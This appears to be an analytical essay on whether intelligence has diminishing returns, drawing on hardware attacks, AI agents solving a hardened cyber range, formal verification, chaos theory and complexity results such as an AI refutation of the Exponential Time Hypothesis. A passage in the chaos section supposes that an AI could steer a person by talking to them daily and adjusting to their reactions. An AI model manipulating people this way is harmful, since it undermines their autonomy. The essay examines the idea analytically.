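Most recent hardware attacks extend these known classes. In 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google made Rowhammer work on all 15 of the newer-type memory modules they tested, despite the manufacturer's built-in protection. Researchers at the University of Toronto extended it to the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor, where flipping a single bit cut one AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Another ETH Zurich attack, VMScape, used a variant of Spectre to steal secrets from the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart.

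In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany published StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that lets whoever runs a server corrupt the work of a supposedly protected virtual machine. The flaw was new, but attackers had long exploited features meant to speed up processors.

Battering RAM, from 2025, describes a more direct attack. A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium built a $50 device that sits between the processor and its memory and defeats the memory encryption that Intel and AMD sell to protect cloud customers' data. Both companies replied that physical attacks were outside their threat models. That is a legitimate limit on what they promise, but customers who don't trust the data centre's staff still have to worry about the device.

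### Known and new kinds of software flaw

The number of known software flaws rose much faster in 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November. Another count was at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI.

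Most of this evidence is about individual vulnerabilities rather than kinds of vulnerability. For example, attackers have exploited buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data, since at least 1988. Finding thousands more shows that software contains many mistakes, but not that people have missed a kind of mistake. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly thinks AI agents have changed the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics.

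Logic bugs are a partial exception. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. Every program has its own rules, many of them unwritten, so even a complete list of known bug classes would not show what to look for in a particular program. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

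Many of the flaws have little value to attackers. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, and that this share has stayed stable. Since the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. Google, which counts exploited flaws far more narrowly, recorded 141 from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month (Greig 2026, *Google*).

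Google attributes the rise to attackers exploiting published flaws more quickly, not to a large increase in previously unknown ones. In one case, an AI agent found a new and serious flaw in BeyondTrust software, but the attackers gained mainly from acting quickly once it was published. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more within a week.

### AI agents on a hardened network

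The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of its easier ranges, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

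The Zero Energy range took five months to build. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

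This is better evidence about the returns to intelligence than the evolved circuits, because it compares more and less capable agents in the same domain. But a pass-or-fail test can exaggerate the difference, since a model that nearly succeeds scores the same as one that makes no progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a more gradual improvement on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the hardest group, which Irregular calls "elite".

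Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They devised new techniques by studying protocols, operating systems and cryptography. This was more inventive than trying a list of known flaws, but it did not uncover a new physical effect like Rowhammer.

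The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. These conditions make the result less impressive as a measure of hacking skill, but it is still a good example of an unlisted option. AISI had worked with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the design, yet the network still allowed something its builders had not intended.

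### What a proof can rule out

Formal verification is the best case against treating computers as boundless. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification and having another program check the proof. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. In later tests for the US defence research agency DARPA, professional hackers started with control of a non-critical part of an unmanned helicopter's software, and seL4 stopped them from reaching the rest.

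*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine code, as one of the first major successes of verification. Researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and several conventional compilers with randomly generated programs. They found errors in every conventional compiler, but none in the verified parts of CompCert after six years of processor time. An attacker searching those parts would presumably find no errors either, however intelligent it was.

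AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that an AI's mistakes matter little here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests open-source software by feeding it unusual inputs.

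According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees hold only for 239 test programs and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library could still give a wrong answer without crashing, or fail when another program uses it in a way the test programs don't.

Most people also run these libraries on other types of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for x86 processors, which are much more common but harder to model. A simple version of a routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions on the processor type in Anthropic's proofs, while the optimised x86 version has 316. Leip's proof assumes, among other things, that the program runs on a specific processor and that nothing outside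 the program interferes with it. If Rowhammer flipped one of the program's bits, the theorem would still be true but would no longer describe that computer.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. For example, the proofs of the seL4 kernel do not cover timing leaks. After Meltdown, the kernel's developers had to change how it arranges memory on affected Intel processors, although nobody had found an error in the proofs.

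Once researchers know about a side channel, they can add it to the model they use in security proofs. Some verified encryption software, including code in the Firefox browser, has a proof that secrets do not affect which instructions it runs or which memory addresses it uses. But in 2022, an attack called Hertzbleed showed that some processors change speed according to how much power they draw, which depends on the data they are processing. Code could therefore take different amounts of time even when it performed the same steps. The proofs had ruled out only the known causes of timing differences.

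### Familiar methods and closed classes

Most attackers don't need physical effects like Rowhammer or Spectre, and nobody has publicly documented a large criminal campaign that used either one. In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, attackers got in through stolen login details in 22% of breaches, software flaws in 20% and phishing in 16%. An attacker who can get a password with a convincing email gains little from an obscure property of memory chips, so these effects are useful mainly against targets that are protected against easier methods.

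An agent that could find such effects quickly and easily might use them more often. But many of the known effects require the attacker to be near the device, run a program on it or take a great many measurements. Proving that the software is free of ordinary flaws can therefore make an attack much harder, even if the hardware is still vulnerable.

Defenders can also prevent whole classes of flaws without proving every program correct. Google's Android team began writing most of its new code in languages that prevent common memory errors, such as buffer overflows. These errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The team did not have to predict each mistake or how an attacker would use it.

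## Chaos as a limit on prediction

A proof about a program holds no matter how intelligent the attacker is. Chaos may similarly limit what intelligence can do in nature. If small errors in what an agent knows about a system grow exponentially, better reasoning soon stops improving its predictions, because the agent started from slightly wrong information.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose an agent measures the state of a chaotic system with a small error δ₀. After a time t, the error has grown to roughly

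δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the agent can tolerate. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Measuring ten times as precisely adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the prediction horizon, whatever the starting precision. If errors double every day, each tenfold gain in precision adds about 3.3 days. An agent with instruments a million times as precise as a rival's can then predict about 20 days further ahead than the rival, and to predict 40 days further it would need instruments a trillion times as precise. The returns to precision are logarithmic, as are the returns to blind search among exponentially distributed options.

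More computing power can make the calculation more accurate, but it can't supply digits that nobody measured. Chaos therefore differs from computational irreducibility, where an agent may have all the information it needs and the obstacle is the amount of calculation.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, worked out the horizon for a simplified game of pinball. Three round discs stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The player tries to launch the ball so that it bounces between the discs for as long as possible.

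Suppose two balls are launched along parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. A ball that hits a disc at an angle θ from head-on was travelling along a line that passes R sin θ from the disc's centre, so the two balls hit at angles that differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Each ball leaves at the same angle it arrived, so their outgoing directions differ by 2dθ. The next disc is at least L away, and by then the paths are at least 2L dθ apart. Because cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R, which is 5.

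An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the size of an atom, therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disc might miss it. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error would reach 2 cm after about three bounces. Making the launcher a million times as accurate, down to the size of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces.

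Heninger considers 12 bounces a limit in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing both the position and the velocity of an object exactly. But the principle matters less for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it would imply a position error of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. The jiggling of the atoms in the discs is probably a more serious obstacle. Even so, reducing the initial error by a factor of ten million adds only about ten bounces to the limit.

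### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Heninger and Aysja Johnson and published by AI Impacts, distinguishes tasks that have no headroom because they are too easy, such as tic-tac-toe, from tasks that have little because they are too hard, such as predicting a pinball's twentieth bounce. A poor human score on a task is therefore not evidence of headroom.

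Heninger and Johnson infer that any provably chaotic system offers diminishing returns to intelligence. This follows from the horizon formula if the task is to forecast the system's exact path. A further argument is needed to show that an agent gains little from greater intelligence when it acts on the system or plans around it.

Heninger and Johnson apply the idea to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny differences enough to change what someone does, but Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence might struggle to gain precise, long-term control over a person, because it could not foresee the person's response to everything it might say or show them.

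People are hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, 160 teams with thousands of facts about each child predicted outcomes such as school grades only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. This doesn't show that chaos made the outcomes hard to predict. But much manipulation doesn't require precise predictions. An advertiser can profit if one more person in a hundred buys the product, without knowing who it will be.

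### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied example. In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that even very simple equations for moving air can be chaotic. The usual estimate is that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit Lorenz. Charney's team found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere.

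Lorenz proposed a stricter limit in 1969. Under the horizon formula, an agent can always predict further ahead by measuring more precisely. But in the atmosphere, small-scale errors grow faster than large ones. An error in one cloud can grow within hours, spread to a storm and then affect the weather of a whole continent. Suppose that removing the largest errors extends the forecast by four days, removing the next largest adds two, then one, and so on. The total gain can never exceed eight days, however good the instruments become. Many researchers reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this limit.

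In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Tobias Selz and George Craig ran ICON, a physics-based weather model, from slightly different starting states and measured how quickly the winds diverged. When the differences were tiny, the typical gap grew about 300-fold in the first 12 hours in the most detailed version of the model. In longer runs with a coarser version, cutting the starting errors from today's level to a tenth of it steadily extended how far ahead the model could forecast. Further cuts helped less and less, and that range levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

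The exact figure depends on how much error a user will accept. Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. They also cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days. Useful forecasts currently reach about ten days, so these estimates leave room to extend them by days rather than months. All the estimates come from simulations, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from slightly different starting conditions.

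### Testing the limit with AI models

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather and now rival the best physics-based models. Researchers can also use them to test the limit on prediction in new ways. In the 2023 pilot study *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig found that one such model, Pangu-Weather, did not reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. If the atmosphere behaved as the model does, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

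None of the six AI models in the 2026 study reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no limit on prediction. Others had a prediction horizon that levelled off, at about 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases, but this was caused by numerical noise from the computer. In two of the models, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor.

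Vonich and Hakim suggest that the AI models may be right, and that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. They ran GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they adjusted the estimated state of the atmosphere to fit the forecast to the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of forecasts, fitted to 32 days of later weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

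Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since finding the right starting states required knowing what happened next. Vonich and Hakim claim that such states exist, which should be impossible if small errors ruin every forecast within two weeks. But the adjusted states reduced the error in GraphCast's four-day forecasts by 62% and in those of another model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%, so much of the adjustment was apparently compensating for GraphCast's own flaws.

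Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Even an adjustment with only 1,536 free parameters, in a model with about 37 million, reduced the error at day ten by 71%. They now doubt their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result, because they can't separate real improvement from overfitting.

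This doubt seems justified. In a chaotic model, tiny changes to the starting state lead to very different weather weeks later, so researchers who already know what the weather was can search through many outcomes for a match. Finding one doesn't show that they would have identified the right starting state from more accurate measurements.

Selz and Craig blame AI models' failure to reproduce the butterfly effect on errors in the training data, which are about a thousand times as large as the disturbances in their main test. But Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame the data's lack of fine detail. They trained AI models on a simulated system with eight slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Models trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect.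 Models trained on the full data showed something like it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The simulated data contained no measurement errors, so such errors cannot be the whole explanation.

The official versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps behaved more like a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. Some of that loss may come from the model's own errors, which have 24 times as many chances to build up.

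More recent kinds of AI model have only partly closed the gap. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, as they should, but the models reproduced the fast initial growth poorly. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine models for a simulated year and found that the stable ones removed noise from their inputs. The fact that a model smooths away small disturbances is poor evidence that the atmosphere does too. The limit of two to three weeks therefore still looks right for day-to-day weather, though it would be more certain if physics-based and AI models agreed.

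### What remains predictable

Critics of the argument from chaos reply that it proves too much, because people live among the same chaotic systems as any AI would and still managed to farm, build cities and land on the Moon. This is a good answer to the view that chaos makes intelligence useless, but Heninger and Johnson explicitly reject that view. It also doesn't show how much more a smarter agent could achieve. People may already have found most of the useful regularities, or only a few of them. Chaos theory doesn't settle which, and forecasting contests are a more direct test for political events.

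Another reply is that an agent can often predict statistics when it can't predict a path. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris at noon on a particular day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than on a typical day in January. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) uses this idea to forecast weather weeks ahead. Its AI model predicts only the slowly changing parts of the weather and ignores details that nobody could forecast. Overall, the model is about as skilful as the leading European physics-based system, and it does better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

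A farmer deciding what to plant may need only the odds of a dry season, while a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town has to know where the hurricane will go. Heninger and Johnson accept that statistics are often predictable and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. But they note that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started.

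An agent can also choose a plan that avoids the unpredictable steps. Heninger gives the example of professional pinball players, who catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns it to them, and repeat the shot. They avoid the chaotic parts of the board as much as possible. The 12-bounce limit therefore applies to only one way of playing, and doesn't show how many points a perfect player could score.

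An agent that avoids chaotic systems gives up whatever it could have gained from them. Sometimes it can't avoid them, because its goal is to predict one. Rivals can also be unpredictable on purpose. Even a superintelligence wins only a third of rock-paper-scissors rounds on average against someone who chooses at random.

### Control in place of prediction

The last reply is that an agent may not need to predict a system it can control. The best-known version comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recalled a talk that John von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. Dyson summarized von Neumann's hopes for using large computers in meteorology as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control" (Today in Science History, *Unstable Quotes*).

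Control works because each new measurement restarts the prediction horizon. A person can balance a broom upright on their palm by watching it and moving their hand, even though they couldn't predict which way it would fall if they stopped. In the pinball example, suppose a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, and a magnet nudges it back on course. The error grows to only about half a millimetre before the next correction, so the magnet can keep the ball on course indefinitely. Without corrections, the ball's path becomes unpredictable after 12 bounces, even with atomic precision at launch.

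The agent still needs information, but can gather it along the way. Because the error grows fivefold per bounce, the agent needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information about the ball's path at each bounce. To predict 12 bounces in advance, it would need all 28 bits before launch.

Using the magnet would break the rules of Heninger's game, in which the player can't touch the ball while it is between the discs. In a real room, the player might be able to add a magnet. Whether chaos limits an agent therefore depends partly on which actions are available, and these also differ between logical chess and chess in a room.

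Control also requires sensors, a way to act on the system, and corrections that arrive before the errors grow too large. A simple controller can often do better than a more intelligent one that responds too slowly. Fusion reactors, for example, hold unstable plasma in place with magnets that respond within thousandths of a second. Such successes show that chaos does not always prevent control, but they may depend more on better equipment than on greater intelligence.

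The weather is much harder to control than a pinball. A small push can have a large effect later, but the agent needs very precise measurements to predict that effect. If small differences double every day, a push grows about a thousandfold in ten days, and so does every measurement error and every disturbance the agent failed to notice. To know what its push will do, the agent must measure the atmosphere over a vast area, more precisely than the size of the push. It could push harder instead, but a mature hurricane releases heat at well over a hundred times the rate at which the world generates electricity. Dyson thought von Neumann's dream had failed, because a small push to a chaotic flow usually just produces a different chaotic flow.

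Influencing a person may be more like balancing the broom. An agent that talks to someone every day can watch how they react and change its approach, so it doesn't have to foresee their behaviour months in advance. If brains are chaotic, the chaos protects people better against a plan that depends on a single message than against a long conversation. If the person stops replying, the agent can no longer observe their reactions or correct its approach, and its predictions start to get worse again.

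## Computational complexity and irreducibility as limits

Even an agent that has all the information it needs may take too long to work out an answer. Computational complexity theory studies how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger.

### Problems that are slow in the worst case

Suppose a host is deciding which of four people to invite, and has to obey rules such as "invite Ann, Bob or Carol" and "leave out Ann, leave out Bob, or invite Dan". Each rule lists up to three conditions, and the guest list must meet at least one condition from every rule. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT, where SAT is short for satisfiability. With four people there are only 2^4, or 16, possible guest lists, so the host can try them all. Each extra person doubles the number of lists. With 100 people, a computer that checked a trillion lists per second could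 need 40 billion years.

An algorithm's worst-case running time is the longest it can take on any input of a given size. For exhaustive search on n people, that is about 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that needs only about 1.618^n steps, which would cut the 40 billion years to about 25 years. Later algorithms lowered the base to about 1.31, but they could still take 10^117 steps for a party of 1,000 people.

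An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, or in other words that P is not equal to NP, but nobody has proved it.

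How much an agent gains from more computing power depends on how quickly the work grows. Suppose it can just manage problems of size 100, and then obtains a million times as much computing power:

| Steps needed for size n | Largest manageable size before | Largest manageable size after |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100,000,000 |
| n² | 100 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2^n | 100 | 120 |

### Naam's calculation

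The writer and technologist Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against an intelligence explosion. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his main example, computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did in the 1950s, but modelling molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take N² steps. Naam wrote that if designing a mind is also an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only about 70% as intelligent as itself.

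The 70% figure appears to come from assuming that designing a mind of ability I takes I² units of work, and that the team, with an ability of 1, can do one unit. A mind of ability 2 would do two units in the same time, which is enough to design a mind of ability √2, or 1.41, about 70% of 2.

On these numbers, however, the team could not have built the mind of ability 2, because that takes four units of work. In a follow-up post, Naam assumed that a mind of ability 1 can create one of ability 2. With quadratic difficulty, that mind can then create one of ability 2.83, a 41% improvement. The next two minds have abilities of 3.36 and 3.67, and the series levels off at 4.

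Naam's broader conclusion holds in this model, because growth slows down and stops. But the ceiling of 4 comes from giving every project the same amount of time. If each project gets twice as long, the ceiling rises to 8, though extra time would help far less if the difficulty grew exponentially. Branwen similarly objects that the follow-up post holds the amount of computation fixed, although a capable agent could acquire more.

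Branwen also points out that an AI could always "design" an equally intelligent successor by copying itself. As Ord noted, growth can still be large before it levels off.

### From hard problems to small consequences

Branwen expands Naam's reasoning into a more general argument that AI will change little. It has roughly five premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
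2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises are true, no single AI has large long-term consequences. A further claim in the argument is that all AIs together would not have large consequences either. Branwen considers each premise questionable or false.

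NP-hardness concerns algorithms that must find an exact answer to every possible input, including the worst. Practical inputs are often much easier, so calling most tasks NP-hard confuses them with their most difficult versions. Branwen cites a program that turned a planning problem into a satisfiability formula with 1.46 million variables and 142 million clauses, and solved it. Other programs have found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 locations. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, made the same point there in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025). He now regards NP-completeness, the property of being both NP-hard and in NP, as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up on a problem.

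One of these approaches is to accept a nearly optimal answer. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. They could show this without knowing the shortest tour because they had also calculated a lower bound on the length of any tour. Their tour is about 7.5 million km long, so a perfect solver could shorten it by at most about 3,600 km.

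This is a strong reply to the claim that machines can't handle large NP-hard problems, but it doesn't show that returns to intelligence are high. Good heuristics leave very little room for improvement on this one task, so a delivery company whose routes were already within 0.0474% of the optimum would gain almost nothing from a smarter planner.

Approximation also has limits, which became firmer in October 2026, when an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz explains in a talk abstract on Scott Aaronson's blog that, for a certain kind of system of equations, finding a solution that satisfies just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even if some solution satisfies 99%. The theorem also shows that the best known approximation guarantees for many optimisation problems can't be improved unless P equals NP. These limits also concern the worst case,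 so they don't conflict with the near-perfect world tour.

An agent can also use what it knows about its inputs. A general sorting method has to work for anything that can be put in order, but whole numbers in a known range can be sorted faster. Or the agent can change the problem. A warehouse robot doesn't need to recognise its surroundings as well as a person does if someone puts barcodes on the floor. This reply is close to Yudkowsky's view of real-world chess, since the agent is using options outside the problem as first stated.

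Complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors such as hardware speed, but these can affect the size of the problems agents can solve. Better code and specialised chips can make the same algorithm many times faster. As the table above shows, the effect on problem size depends on how quickly the running time grows. With quadratic growth, a million-fold speed-up allows problems a thousand times as large, so the premise that agents can solve only "slightly larger" problems is wrong. With 2^n growth, the same speed-up adds only 20 to the size, so the premise is right, provided the agent needs an exact answer in the worst case.

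A slightly better solution can bring a much greater reward, most clearly when agents compete. Branwen mentions logistics companies, whose profit margins are only a few per cent. If one has revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million, cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit by about a third. But if all its rivals make the same saving, competition will probably force the companies to pass most of it on to customers, who then pay about 1% less.

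Small advantages can also accumulate. By Branwen's figures, the chess program Komodo had an expected score of 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would have a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. In other cases the gains multiply, so if a scientist's output is the product of ten skills, improving each by 10% raises output by 159%.

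These replies defeat the general argument, because it needs all five premises. Branwen concludes that complexity classes give little guidance about what agents can do, and show at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. For example, deciding who wins from a position on a generalised Go board is very hard in the worst case, yet programs play Go far better than people do. But the lack of this ceiling doesn't show that returns to intelligence are high. Showing that would take evidence about particular tasks.

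### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Branwen's list of ways around a complexity barrier includes the possibility that the barrier rests on a mistaken conjecture. A famous conjecture of this kind turned out to be mistaken in October 2026.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Researchers had lowered the base of the exponential running time from 2 to 1.618 and then to about 1.31. If ETH is true, they cannot get it arbitrarily close to 1.

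The strong version, SETH, holds that the best possible running time approaches the 2^n of exhaustive search as the formulas' clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

The evidence for these conjectures was mostly that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. About two years before ETH was refuted, Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing it, which he published after the refutation in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He noted that the record of failure was not mathematical evidence, and wished for a theorem that supported ETH more firmly. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

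OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations on the same Monday, 26 October 2026, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). An OpenAI model had found an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive c, which contradicts ETH. The algorithm works for any fixed clause length and also counts the solutions. A slightly weaker bound, which still refutes ETH, has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

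Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, also with a Lean proof. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, in 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's own manuscripts as a form of raw research data that experts still had to turn into understanding. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali began that work within days, each publishing simpler proofs.

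### What the refutation changed

Researchers had used ETH and SETH to argue that many problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives several examples that have now lost this support. ETH implied that finding a clique of k members, a group in a network who are all connected to each other, takes roughly as long as trying every group of that size. SETH implied that no algorithm could find two vectors at right angles in a list much faster than by comparing every pair. It also implied that computing the edit distance between two texts of length n, the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, takes roughly n² steps.

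Fortnow points out that these implications could still be true. Researchers have lost one reason for thinking the problems are hard, and somebody might now find faster algorithms for them.

The new algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP, either. Every such problem can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation may need many more variables. A simple encoding of a tour of 100 cities uses one variable for each combination of a city and a position in the tour, or 10,000 in all. Even an algorithm that took only 2^(n/100) steps on 3-SAT would need 2^100 steps, about as many as the best known exact methods already need. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, far faster than OpenAI's algorithm.

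The algorithm doesn't speed up 3-SAT in practice either. With natural logarithms and without the hidden constant, the fraction in the exponent is still 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for 10^100 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used the choices in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the main bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The simpler version in the main text does so for every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. Both versions therefore search exhaustively on any formula that a computer could store, and the 1985 algorithm has a better guarantee on those formulas.

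Szeider's thresholds apply to OpenAI's algorithm as written, and later versions may do better. Something similar happened in linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints. The first polynomial-time algorithm for it, in 1979, was too slow to be useful, but another in 1984 worked well in practice. On the other hand, the matrix multiplication algorithms that are the fastest known in theory have been useless in practice for decades.

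The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The conjecture that this takes essentially n² steps was disproved in the same month as ETH. An Anthropic model supplied the key idea for doing it in n^1.9992 steps, which is about 1% fewer for a list of a million numbers, before counting overhead. The same work reduced the time for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from n³ to n^2.9995.

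Gasarch notes that, of four hardness assumptions he liked, three turned out to be false and only Unique Games turned out to be true. He suggests using weaker conjectures instead, such as that 3SUM takes at least about n^1.5 steps, and jokes that an AI may then find an algorithm slightly faster than that.

These results are strong evidence against treating experts' failure to find something as a limit on what can be found. Specialists had studied ETH for 27 years and missed an algorithm. But the results are so far poor evidence of high returns. The AI found an unlisted option, but not one that was far better in practice, because nobody can yet use it to schedule a delivery, check a circuit or solve any other practical problem faster.

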